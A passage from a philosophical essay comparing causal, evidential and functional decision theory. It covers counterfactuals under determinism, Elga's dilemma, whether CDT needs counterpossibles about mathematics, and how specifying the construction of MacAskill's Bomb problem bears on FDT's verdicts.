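Both versions still assume that there is a fact about what the chances would be. Lewis conceded, with misgivings, that this assumption is a special case of conditional excluded middle. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce do not make it. Suppose taking a bet means tossing one of two coins, whose chances of landing heads are 0.5 and 0.6, and there is no fact about which coin the agent would have picked up, or even about how likely she would have been to pick up each. Joyce's theory requires her credence in heads, supposing she bets, to lie between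 two bounds that depend on the counterfactual chances. No such chance exists here, so the bounds are 0 and 1, which allow any credence. Gallow mentions that she could instead average the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by her credences about which coin she tosses if she bets. If those credences are equal, her credence in heads, supposing she bets, is 0.55.

So when the chances are settled, CDT gives a determinate and sensible verdict on the untaken bet, and only its simplest formula gives the absurd value of zero. Some indeterminacy remains when the chances themselves are unsettled. A ticket that costs $0.52 and pays $1 on heads would be a bad purchase with the first coin and a good one with the second, and CDT must rely on something subjective to recommend for or against buying it.

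### Causes without counterfactuals

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 for distinguishing two theories. Counterfactual decision theory, which he prefers, ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Causal decision theory "properly so-called" ranks them by their effects, which might seem simpler because it avoids counterfactuals. Gallow replies that counterfactual decision theory is just the most popular form of CDT. CDT's founders all ranked acts by what would happen, or accepted a formulation that did, and disagreed mainly about how much of what would happen is determinate.

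However one uses the names, a theory that relied on causes alone would be worse than one that uses counterfactuals. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment imagines that the agent and Mary each have a button, and that the world will improve tomorrow if either presses. Once one of them has pressed, the other's button stops working. The agent is certain that Mary will press shortly after eight, when it will be too late for the agent to press. If the agent presses first, she causes the improvement, and if she doesn't, Mary does. Under a rule that favors acts with good effects, the agent should press. But she has no reason to prefer pressing, because the improvement will happen anyway and she doesn't care who causes it. Counterfactuals give the right answer because the world would improve whatever she did. This is a good reason to keep counterfactuals in CDT, along with any indeterminacy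 they bring.

### What conditional excluded middle does to the gap between CDT and EDT

Gibbard and Harper proved a result in 1978 that limits where this indeterminacy can arise. In any case where the agent does a, the conditional a □→ s is true exactly when s is. If the conditional is true and she does a, then s follows. If she does a and s is true, the conditional "if she did a, s would not obtain" must be false, and conditional excluded middle then makes a □→ s true. So, in Fusco's presentation,

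P(a □→ s ∣ a) = P((a □→ s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s ∣ a).

The credence in the counterfactual, given that the agent performs the act, equals the conditional probability that EDT uses. Fusco shows that the same holds for Lewis's version, with the expected chance of s in place of s.

To see what this means for the two theories, we can split CDT's probability into two parts:

P(a □→ s) = P(a) · P(s ∣ a) + P(not a) · P(a □→ s ∣ not a).

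The first part uses only EDT's probability, so any disagreement between CDT and EDT comes from cases in which the agent does something else. In Newcomb's problem, if she is as undecided as the agent who lost money to the bookmaker, the two parts are 0.5 × 0.99 and 0.5 × 0.01. They sum to 0.5, so CDT values one-boxing at $500,000. As she becomes almost certain that she will take one box, that value rises toward $990,000, which is EDT's value. CDT's value for two-boxing also rises, toward $991,000, while EDT's stays at $11,000. The theories then nearly agree on the value of the act she expects to perform, but still differ by about $980,000 on the value of the alternative.

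Andy Egan had hoped for a theory between CDT and EDT. In his example, Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that causes both murderous urges and bad aim. She is fairly confident of her aim because she doubts that she will shoot, so CDT may recommend shooting. Egan thinks she should instead use her credence that she would hit him *given that she shoots*, which is low. But by Gibbard and Harper's result, this change to CDT makes it recommend whatever EDT does, including one-boxing, which Egan wanted to avoid.

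The proof doesn't need conditional excluded middle if we accept directly that a □→ s is true whenever a and s are both true. This weaker assumption changes the value of the untaken bet in an odd way. The conditionals about losing $99 and $100 are then both false exactly when the agent declines, so the simple formula values the bet at −$99.50 times her credence that she will take it. If that credence is 10%, the bet is worth −$9.95, and if she is certain to decline, it is worth nothing. Only the results of the act she doesn't perform are unsettled, and she will never observe them.

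### Choosing otherwise in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world, the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time. Wolfgang Schwarz's 2014 blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains why this is awkward for CDT. An agent deciding whether to raise her arm has no control over the past or the laws, so she should hold both fixed, but together they determine whether she raises her arm.

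When she supposes that she does otherwise, she must also suppose that either the laws or the past would have been different. Lewis thought it would be the laws. On his account, the nearest world where she raises her arm has the same past as ours until shortly before she acts, when a small "miracle" occurs, an event that breaks one of our laws. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and changes the past, all the way back to the beginning of the universe, though perhaps only in microscopic ways.

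Arif Ahmed turned this choice into a series of objections to CDT. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, discuss his case of a scientist who has strong evidence for L, a system of deterministic laws. She must end her paper by endorsing L or denying it, and cares only about being right. Suppose her credence in L is 0.99. It seems obvious that she should endorse it. On Lewis's account, however, her prospects look like this, assuming that L, if false, would still be false whichever she did:

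| | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | right | right, since a law would be broken |
| L is true and she denies it | wrong, since a law would be broken | wrong |
| L is false | wrong | right |

Let e be her credence that she will endorse L, and suppose that her choice tells her nothing about whether L is true. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, endorsing L is worth 0.99e and denying it is worth 0.99e + 0.01. So whatever the value of e, CDT recommends that she deny a theory she is 99% sure of. This recommendation is determinate but hard to believe.

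Dorr's account gets this case right, since L would be true whatever she wrote. But it gets similar cases wrong, as Gallow shows with a pair of bets in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should plainly take bet A. On Lewis's account, though, if she takes A and wins $10, she would have won $11 with B, because choosing B would have required a miracle. If she takes B and wins $1, she would have won nothing with A. B comes out $1 better either way, so CDT recommends it. If the bets are changed from whether a miracle happens to whether the universe began in a certain state, c, and she is certain that it did, she should again take A. Lewis's account now agrees, because on it the universe would have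 begun the same way whichever bet she took, but Dorr's account makes B look $1 better.

If there is a fact about whether the laws or the past would have been different, CDT gives a definite verdict about both bets, and one of the verdicts is wrong. If there is no such fact, its verdict about each bet is indeterminate, since one way of settling it favors A and the other favors B. That would be deep indeterminacy of the kind MacAskill finds in FDT. It would come from the meaning of "if she chose otherwise," and learning more physics would not remove it. Gallow considers saying only that a miracle *might* have happened, and finds this no more plausible than saying one would have.

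### A bet on what the past has fixed

*Causal Decision Theory is false* presents another of Ahmed's cases, a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now. This case mentions neither miracles nor the beginning of the universe.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

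Suppose she is certain that the past determines her choice. If she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. CDT holds P fixed because P is about yesterday. If p is her credence in P, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends Bet 1.

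Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one isn't taking that very bet. But the argument for taking Bet 1 has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes, with yesterday's state of the world in place of the predictor. As long as the agent holds the past fixed, CDT gives a determinate and implausible verdict, as it did for the scientist.

### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga argued in 2022 that a causal decision theorist cannot avoid all these results by adopting another account of supposition, if that account also recommends two-boxing. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out Elga's two problems before answering them. In both, the agent either raises her hand or keeps it down, and she is confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws.

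In the first problem, raising her hand is a bet on D and keeping it down is a bet against D, for the same prize. She should raise it. The second problem is a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be a description of the distant past. D and H together entail that she raises her hand, and D and the falsity of H together entail that she keeps it down. She receives a large sum if H is true, whatever she does, and a small extra sum if she keeps her hand down. The large sum depends only on the past, so a causal decision theorist says to keep her hand down.

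Elga assumes that an agent should never give credence to an impossible combination, even when she is supposing something. His proof works as follows, with $1,000,000 and $1,000 as the two sums.

1. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. So H is at least as probable as D.
2. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. So H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
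3. To bet on D in the first problem, she must think D more probable, supposing she raises her hand, than its falsity is, supposing she keeps it down. Say these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.
4. In the second problem, raising her hand is then worth at least 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Keeping it down is worth at most 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

She raises her hand in both problems. Any difference between the two probabilities in step 3 has the same effect if the extra sum is small enough. So an agent who bets sensibly on the laws cannot also follow CDT in every Newcomb problem of this kind. Lewis's account fails the first problem and Dorr's fails the second.

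### Keeping both the laws and the past

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep the laws and the past fixed. The first gives up Elga's assumption about impossible combinations. Following Daniel Nolan, they allow the nearest world to be an impossible one, where the past and the laws are the same as ours but the agent does what they rule out. They require this world to have as few impossibilities as it can beyond the one that makes her choice different, so that it doesn't contain every other contradiction too. The scientist would then be right to endorse L exactly when L is true, so endorsing is worth 0.99 and denying 0.01. CDT gets this result with the same device that some philosophers use to interpret FDT's false equations, and it needs a similar ranking of impossible worlds by nearness.

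Williamson and Sandgren's second proposal requires no impossible worlds. They read the scientist's paper as a claim about the actual world, where "actual" refers to our world even when we discuss other ones. Suppose L is true of our world. If she had denied it, some law would have been broken in that world, but her denial would still have been wrong about ours. The values are again 0.99 and 0.01. A critic can insist that the bet is about whichever world she would have ended up in. They answer that CDT should apply only when the agent's choice doesn't affect which dependency hypothesis is true. This bet breaks that condition, so CDT "offers no advice" about it. They doubt that a rational agent needs advice about such a bet, which is fair, but this is still a deterministic case where CDT has no verdict.

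Gallow instead uses causal models, which evaluate a counterfactual by holding fixed whatever the agent's choice doesn't causally influence. Her choice of bet doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs or how the universe began, so if she had taken B, there would have been no miracle and the universe would still have begun in state c. Bet A is then worth $10 and bet B $1 in both versions of the case. But Gallow has to reject a principle that holds on most theories of counterfactuals, that if two things would have been so, anything they jointly entail would have been so too. Otherwise it would follow that if she had taken B, she would have taken A.

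These replies make CDT's verdicts about the scientist and Gallow's bets determinate and sensible. They don't help with Ahmed's bet on P, where Bet 1 looks better because the past is held fixed, as Williamson and Sandgren admit of their own proposals. Williamson and Sandgren also imagine that a physicist friend tells the scientist that L, if true, determines that she will not endorse it. CDT still implies that she should endorse L, although she could then be right only if the impossible happened.

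### Leaving out what cannot happen

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) proposes a modified theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, to deal with such cases. The agent ignores any outcome that she knows would violate the actual laws, and rescales her remaining credences so that they add up to one. In the bet on P, she cannot take Bet 1 and win, or take Bet 2 and lose. Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

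Kment shows that a simple change to the bets makes the rule ineffective. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If an agent takes Bet 1, P is certain to be false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. She should therefore take Bet 2. But she could win or lose either bet without violating any law, so Selective CDT removes no outcomes. It values Bet 1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 at 0.6p, so it recommends Bet 1.

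Joyce defends CDT's original advice. He argues that if determinism is true, the agent has only one option and faces no real choice, so she should consider only what would happen if determinism were false. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Toby Solomon also thinks that a deliberating agent must set determinism aside. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even an agent who is almost certain of determinism should take the second option, because it pays a dollar more if determinism is false. It is also unclear what Joyce could advise an agent who is completely certain of determinism, since he would leave her no possibilities to consider.

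Kment's own theory changes what the agent supposes. When she evaluates an act, she assumes that the act is compatible with every fact her decision doesn't influence. If those facts determine her choice, this amounts to assuming that she performs the act, and she reasons as EDT recommends. If they leave her choice open, she reasons as CDT recommends. When she is unsure, she takes a weighted average:

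U(a) = w × (EDT's value of a) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value of a).

Here w is her credence that her choice is determined, given that a is compatible with the facts she can't influence. She calculates one value assuming that her choice is determined and the other assuming that it isn't. In the bet on P she is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and she takes Bet 2.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty. On Kment's theory, if she is certain that her choice is determined, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that it isn't, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. One-boxing is therefore better whenever w is above about 0.001. If she also thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, w passes that threshold once her credence that her choice is determined is above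 about 0.2%. Few two-boxers could rule out determinism so firmly, so in practice the theory is much closer to EDT than the word "hybrid" suggests.

Its advice also jumps suddenly. If the facts outside the agent's influence give one of her acts a chance of 0.9999, she should take both boxes, but if they determine the act completely, she should take one. Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible, which he considers reasonable on other grounds. MacAskill makes a very similar complaint about FDT, that its advice changes abruptly as a regularity becomes a predictor. But the two cases differ in a way that matters for indeterminacy, because whether the past and the laws determine a choice is a question about physics, and an agent who doesn't know the answer can represent her ignorance with w.

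### Changing credences and changing contexts

Fusco accepts Elga's proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof shows that no single set of credences supports both betting on D and keeping one's hand down in the Newcomb problem. But an agent's credences change as she deliberates, as they do for the man in Damascus, and the two problems may lead her to different credences.

In Fusco's example, a reliable predictor has left an agent $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go there. At first she is 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken, so staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. But if she boards the bus anyway and becomes confident that she will reach Secaucus, the value of going approaches $15 and the value of staying approaches zero. Each choice looks best once she is sure that she will make it, and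 Fusco thinks a rational agent may do either. Similarly, an agent in Elga's problems can become confident that she will raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second.

This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't show how CDT reaches the right verdict in the first problem. If supposing a different choice always means supposing a broken law, betting against D stays 0.01 ahead, as it did for the scientist, no matter how her credences change. If it always means supposing a different past, raising her hand stays better in the Newcomb problem. CDT's verdicts therefore still depend partly on the account of supposition, and Fusco takes no position on whether the laws or the past would have been different.

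McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, thinks the answer varies with context. Suppose Fred has stepped back from the edge of a roof with no net below. One friend says that he would have died if he had jumped. Another says that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both seem right, because the first holds fixed the missing net and the second Fred's wish to live. McNamara argues that the usual version of CDT does not adequately account for this flexibility, and he develops a contextualist version that gives the sensible answers in Ahmed's cases.

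His simplest example is a bet that pays the agent $1 if the past and the laws determine that she accepts it, and costs her $1 if they don't. If she is certain of determinism, she can be certain that she will win $1 if she accepts. But if she holds the past fixed and has only 20% credence that she is determined to accept, accepting is worth 0.2 × $1 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.60, so under CDT she should decline. In a context that lets the past vary with her choice, accepting is worth $1.

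But in the standard Newcomb problem she has to hold the past fixed, or CDT will no longer recommend taking both boxes. A contextualist therefore needs a rule for which context applies to which decision. What Fred's friends say shows which facts they are holding fixed, but an agent deciding alone may have no similar guide. If two contexts suited her decision equally well, CDT would give her two verdicts, and no fact would determine which one to follow.

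## Whether causal decision theory also needs counterfactuals about mathematics

FDT's counterpossibles concern mathematics, which could not have been different, unlike the past and the laws of nature that create CDT's problem with determinism. Some defenders of FDT argue that CDT also depends on suppositions about mathematics, and that this dependence is therefore no reason to reject FDT in favor of CDT.

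### Changing the act but not the function

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent, Carl, who faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. He takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When asked what he would have got by taking only box B, he says "nothing," because B was empty. But in that case the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think Carl goes wrong by imagining a different act while holding his decision function fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336.

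Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal decision theory (CDT) involves counterfactuals about mathematics. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine a case in which her decision function outputs "one box." He adds that the versions of CDT due to Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't evaluate ordinary options by supposing anything impossible, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

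This reply depends on what "her decision function" refers to. If it names the particular function that Carl has, d, then a case in which d outputs "one box" is mathematically impossible, and CDT needs counterpossibles after all. Schwarz needs the phrase to mean whatever function Carl would have had, as in Kocurek's version of FDT. The following four statements cannot all be true:

- Carl runs the function d.
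- On his present input, d outputs "two boxes."
- Carl's body does what his function outputs.
- Carl takes one box.

Anyone who supposes that Carl takes one box has to give up one of the other three statements. An FDT agent gives up the statement about what d outputs, the only mathematical truth among them. A causal decision theorist can instead suppose that Carl ran a slightly different function, or that his body failed to carry out the decision. Lewis's small miracle could bring about either, depending on when it happened. Similarly, a calculator could show 3159 for 6288 + 1048 if it were broken. The case is impossible only if we also suppose that the calculator works properly.

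The predictor's mistake doesn't require false mathematics either. It worked out correctly what d outputs, and in the imagined case Carl did something else.

The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* bases a similar argument on determinism. Its example is a robot named Chell, who can only do what her circuits determine. According to the post, CDT has her imagine acting differently under the same laws and from the same earlier state, which is a contradiction. Bentham's Bulldog replies that CDT never requires this. The version of CDT with impossible worlds does require it, but Lewis lets the laws differ and Dorr lets the past differ. The post's author later added a correction, after a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about functions with different outputs, not about different initial conditions. Determinism therefore doesn't show that CDT shares FDT's difficulty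 with mathematics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that both theories have the same difficulty explaining control. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can have only one output on a given input. If an FDT agent can't control her function's output, they say, a deterministic CDT agent can't control her act. This fairly answers the objection that nobody controls mathematics, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody knows what would be true if the mathematics were different.

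They have a more promising defense, which is to treat an agent's hypothetical scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as descriptions of possible worlds. An impossible scenario is then no defect if it leads to good decisions, and they argue that CDT's scenarios often don't. Suppose that in Death in Damascus the man's life is worth $1,000 and the journey costs $1. A CDT agent deliberates until staying and fleeing each seem worth $499.50. Someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499.50 before he pays for it, so he refuses. Yet he is certain that Death will find him without the coin, and with it he would have an even chance of surviving.

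This is a serious objection to CDT, though Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would reject the criticism of their theory in a similar case from Ahmed. But the objection concerns whether CDT's suppositions are good guides to action. Those suppositions are still about where a man goes, and CDT gives each option a definite value.

### Whether physics is mathematics

Abram Demski argued for a similar conclusion without mentioning decision functions. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he wrote that "physics is math," so counterfactuals about physics are ultimately counterfactuals about mathematics. The argument is easiest to follow if we accept the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure. Which box an agent takes is then a mathematical fact, and supposing that she took the other means supposing a mathematical falsehood.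 Demski thought a causal decision theorist should not have to deny this hypothesis, and should still be able to make decisions if it were true. He concluded, though he didn't expect others to agree readily, that it must be possible for physical counterfactuals to be logical ones, perhaps of a different sort from FDT's.

Another commenter replied that physics can often be described as a dynamical system, a set of possible states with a rule for how each state leads to the next. Such a system is a mathematical object, but it has its own counterfactuals, which we evaluate by changing the state at some moment and running the rule forward. Suppose the state is a number that starts at 1 and doubles every second.

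| Seconds elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| If the state after 2 seconds had been 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

In the counterfactual, the system breaks its doubling rule once while arithmetic stays the same, so we don't have to suppose that 2 × 2 = 5. The commenter conceded that violating a physical law has consequences but maintained that such counterfactuals are well defined.

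Demski agreed and said that he no longer endorsed his argument, because "one has to say more than 'physics is math'" to show that logical counterfactuals matter. He withdrew the inference that CDT needs logical counterfactuals because physics is mathematical, but he did not concede that CDT can do without them. His remark about Tegmark, which he did not mention again, seems to depend on the same inference. A causal decision theorist in Tegmark's universe could change the structure's state and run it forward, which would describe a different structure without saying anything false about the original. Demski did not withdraw his arguments about how agents learn causal structure and about EDT agents that can prove what they will do, neither of which depends on that inference.

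The commenter's method still requires someone to decide which state to change. *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* gives the example of Hal, a deterministic robot who shoots a man in the middle of a busy road. Hal might not have shot him because a car hit Hal first, because his software crashed, or because his programmers had given him a rule against killing. Each of these changes has definite results, but the phrase "if Hal had not shot him" does not specify which one to make. An online essay, *a philosophical kernel biting analytic bullets*, rejects causal counterfactuals altogether. It argues that science cannot settle counterfactuals that involve violations of physical law, because we can never observe what happens when a law is violated. These are real difficulties for CDT, but they concern counterfactuals about physics rather than mathematics.

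FDT's supporters can use the commenter's method too, at least for exact copies. Suppose we describe the twin prisoner's dilemma as a computer program that runs the agent's function f in two places, once for her and once for her twin. To evaluate defecting, a causal decision theorist replaces f with the instruction "defect" only where it runs for the agent, while an FDT supporter replaces it in both places. Either edit produces an ordinary program we can run, and neither requires us to assume a false equation. But if a predictor uses a program that merely resembles f, f may not appear in a second place, and then the method doesn't tell us what else to edit. The method therefore helps FDT mainly with exact copies, where its supporters already had the clearest account of what would change.

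### Learning what depends on what

MacAskill called FDT a promissory note, and Demski replied that CDT is one too, because it doesn't explain how an agent learns what causes what. Demski credits the argument to Yudkowsky's work on timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT.

Much of the explanation of causal structure comes from outside decision theory. Suppose a switch and a lamp are each on half the time, and both are on or both off 90% of the time. These figures fit the switch controlling the lamp, the lamp controlling the switch, or something else controlling both. An experimenter can test whether the switch controls the lamp by tossing a fair coin to set the switch. If the lamp still matches the switch 90% of the time, the switch controls the lamp, but if it matches only half the time, the switch does not. Pearl's general account of such inferences has no counterpart for subjunctive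 dependence, so Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's.

Their example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, shows why the same experiment is not enough. Both calculators happen to be pink. Someone can test whether the colors depend on each other by putting a green calculator in Paris and checking that the one in Tokyo stays pink. The corresponding test on their answers would require changing what 6288 + 1048 equals. Typing a different sum into the Paris calculator, or breaking it, doesn't affect the display in Tokyo. The two displays are therefore independent by the standard of the lamp experiment. Yet someone who hasn't worked out the sum can see 7336 in Paris and be almost sure what the calculator in Tokyo shows.

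Observation without experiment gives a different result. Suppose a learner who can't do arithmetic watches both calculators work through thousands of sums. Their displays always agree, and no signal passes between them, so the learner might infer a hidden common cause. Calculators on Earth may well have one, because their designs share a history. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on different sides of the universe. The hidden "cause" would then just be the mathematical function.

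Demski expects ordinary methods for testing causality to make this substitution. They aren't designed for uncertainty about logic, so they would treat it like uncertainty about physics and tend to produce the kind of structure that FDT needs. He doesn't think this would necessarily serve FDT well, because it would happen by accident. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, a learner who has never heard of lesions would also infer a hidden common cause of smoking and cancer. The learner couldn't tell from the data whether a hidden cause is a function or a lesion, but FDT treats the two differently.

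### The robot and its copy

Demski also doubts that causal structure is the easier kind to learn. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move as the robot. He suggests that the robot would more easily infer that it controls the copy than work out that they run on different computers and are causally independent.

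A robot that makes that inference will cooperate even if it follows CDT, because it will think that cooperating makes the copy cooperate too. Trying out both moves will not correct its mistake, because the copy tries the same moves in the same rounds. A random-number program won't help either if both machines start it from the same seed.

An engineer who can reach the machines could run a better experiment. Before each round, she resets both machines, gives them the same input, and tosses a fair coin to set the robot's move, overriding its program. She leaves the copy alone. The copy still makes the move its program outputs, so the two moves match in only about half the rounds. This shows that the robot's physical move doesn't affect the copy's move in the same round. A CDT robot that knew this would defect, as a CDT agent does against her twin.

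The experiment settles the causal question, but the coin bypasses the robot's program. In the rounds where the program itself decides, the moves always match. The engineer could also rewrite the program, which would change both machines if she did it before making the copy, but only the robot if she rewrote its program afterwards. An FDT agent has to suppose that the original program gives a different output on the same input, and that doesn't happen in any of these experiments.

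### Where the comparison holds

Demski is right that CDT takes its causal structure as given. Even with a complete causal graph, an agent can use Pearl's method to work out what would follow from setting a variable, but not which variable represents her choice. The engineer's coin sets the robot's physical move, and CDT's supporters think a choice should be treated as setting that move too. No experiment on the robot and its copy could show that they are right, because FDT's supporters accept the same results and think a choice should be treated as setting the program's output.

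CDT is still in a better position once we have settled which variable each theory sets. The consequences of a physical move are a matter of physics, and the engineer can discover them by choosing the move with a coin over enough rounds. Setting a function's output has clear consequences for exact copies, but no experiment described so far would determine its consequences for a program that merely resembles the robot's. Bentham's Bulldog argues that CDT would have an advantage even if it did need counterpossibles, because a CDT agent would have to imagine an impossible act while holding fixed everything the act does not cause, whereas an FDT agent also has to determine which other algorithms would have changed along with hers.

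## Whether a fuller description of the problem removes the indeterminacy

Sometimes a decision problem has no clear answer only because its description leaves something out. Whether an agent should bet on a coin depends on the odds, for example, and stating them settles the question. Some of the indeterminacy in FDT's verdicts may arise this way. The best-known example is Bomb, which MacAskill devised for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to show that FDT gives terrible advice.

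### What the simulation sees

In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. It put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and put nothing there if it expected her to take Left. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). It wrote in a note that it had predicted Right and had therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

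CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's algorithm had output "Left," the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this is much worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

But MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, and FDT's recommendation depends on it. Suppose the simulation sees an empty Left box. It takes Left, which is free, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. An agent who sees a bomb anyway can conclude that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. Her response to the bomb didn't affect the prediction, because the simulation never faced a bomb. FDT therefore recommends paying, as CDT and EDT do.

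Suppose the simulation sees a bomb, as the agent does. If she is disposed to take Left even when she sees a bomb, the simulation takes Left, and the real box is almost certain to be empty. If she is disposed to pay, she will almost certainly find a bomb and pay. On this version FDT does recommend Left. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rewrites the example to make this version explicit, crediting Stuart Armstrong with pointing out the gap.

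Another commenter noticed a third possibility, that the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. Her action depends on what she sees, which depends on the forecast. If she takes Left when it is empty and Right when she sees a bomb, either forecast will come true. The description of the problem must therefore include which forecast the predictor makes.

In the version in which the simulation sees a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the simulation. Armstrong argues that she almost certainly is, and should take Left. But she is almost certainly the simulation only if she is going to take Left. If she is going to take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so she is about equally likely to be either. A CDT agent who wants to save the real agent $100 could therefore settle on either choice. If she expects to take Left, she thinks that she is almost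 certainly the simulation and that taking Left will keep the real box empty. If she expects to take Right, she thinks there is about an even chance that taking Left would kill her.

Another commenter considers an agent who cares only about what happens to herself. If she is the simulation, she stops existing as soon as she chooses, so she may as well choose as though she were real and pay the $100. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me." So a full description of Bomb must also specify whether the simulation has experiences and whose welfare the agent values. MacAskill could add both details without changing FDT.

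### A procedure that puts agents into the problem

Demski concludes from Bomb that anyone who states a decision problem should specify exactly how agents are put into it, which he calls the problem's construction. For Bomb, this could mean taking an agent, simulating her response to a bomb, using the simulation to decide whether to put a bomb in the box, with the stated error rate, and then showing her the result. The construction gives a probability to every possible outcome, including her finding an empty box. Demski judges an agent by how well she does on average over all these outcomes.

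The same scene can be set up in different ways. An experimenter might put a bomb in front of every subject and leave a false note about a predictor. A subject would then see exactly what the agent sees in Bomb, but taking Left would simply kill her. MacAskill's description starts with the bomb already in front of the agent, and Demski admits that UDT in a sense "changes the problem" by going back to the earlier probabilities. He thinks this is legitimate because MacAskill's description includes an error rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise.

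Demski makes the idea more precise in *Coherent Care* (2026). A decision procedure takes a situation (the agent's beliefs and available acts) and returns an act. A decision problem takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some chance involved. The problem can run the procedure in several situations, including hypothetical ones, but cannot read its code. By this definition, Bomb is a decision problem but Troll Bridge isn't, because the troll responds to the agent's reasons.

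This definition allows a test that Demski calls calibration. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when that procedure is run in it. The smoking lesion problem fails this test for CDT, because smoking can't be correlated with the lesion in a population where everyone follows CDT. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticize a theory for what it recommends to an agent with false information. He notes that David Lewis disagreed and thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well.

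Demski gives two definitions of calibration that treat Bomb differently. On the first, the agent's beliefs when she sees a bomb must equal her prior probabilities given that observation, and the predictor may ask what she would do if she saw something that never appears. On the second, her beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions when she makes the decision, including in the simulation. An agent disposed to take Left almost never faces a real bomb, so on this definition she shouldn't be certain that the bomb in front of her is real, although in MacAskill's description she is. Demski says the first definition favors UDT and the second favors theories that update on what the agent observes. He sees merit in both, so requiring a construction still leaves a choice about what counts as describing the problem accurately.

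### Bomb as a game tree

UDT ranks policies by a prior that the problem's construction fixes, so it has a clear standard of success. Demski considers this standard exact for one-player games that can be drawn as a tree. Each fork in the tree is either a chance event with a stated probability or a decision by the player, and each path ends in a utility. Decisions that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and she must follow the same policy at all of them.

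In the version of Bomb where the simulation sees a bomb, the simulation's decision and the real agent's decision on seeing a bomb are in the same information set. Let B be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. If we leave out the foolish option of paying when Left is empty, the tree looks like this:

- Her policy is to take Left if she sees a bomb.
  - With probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴, the predictor forecasts correctly and leaves the box empty. She takes Left and loses nothing.
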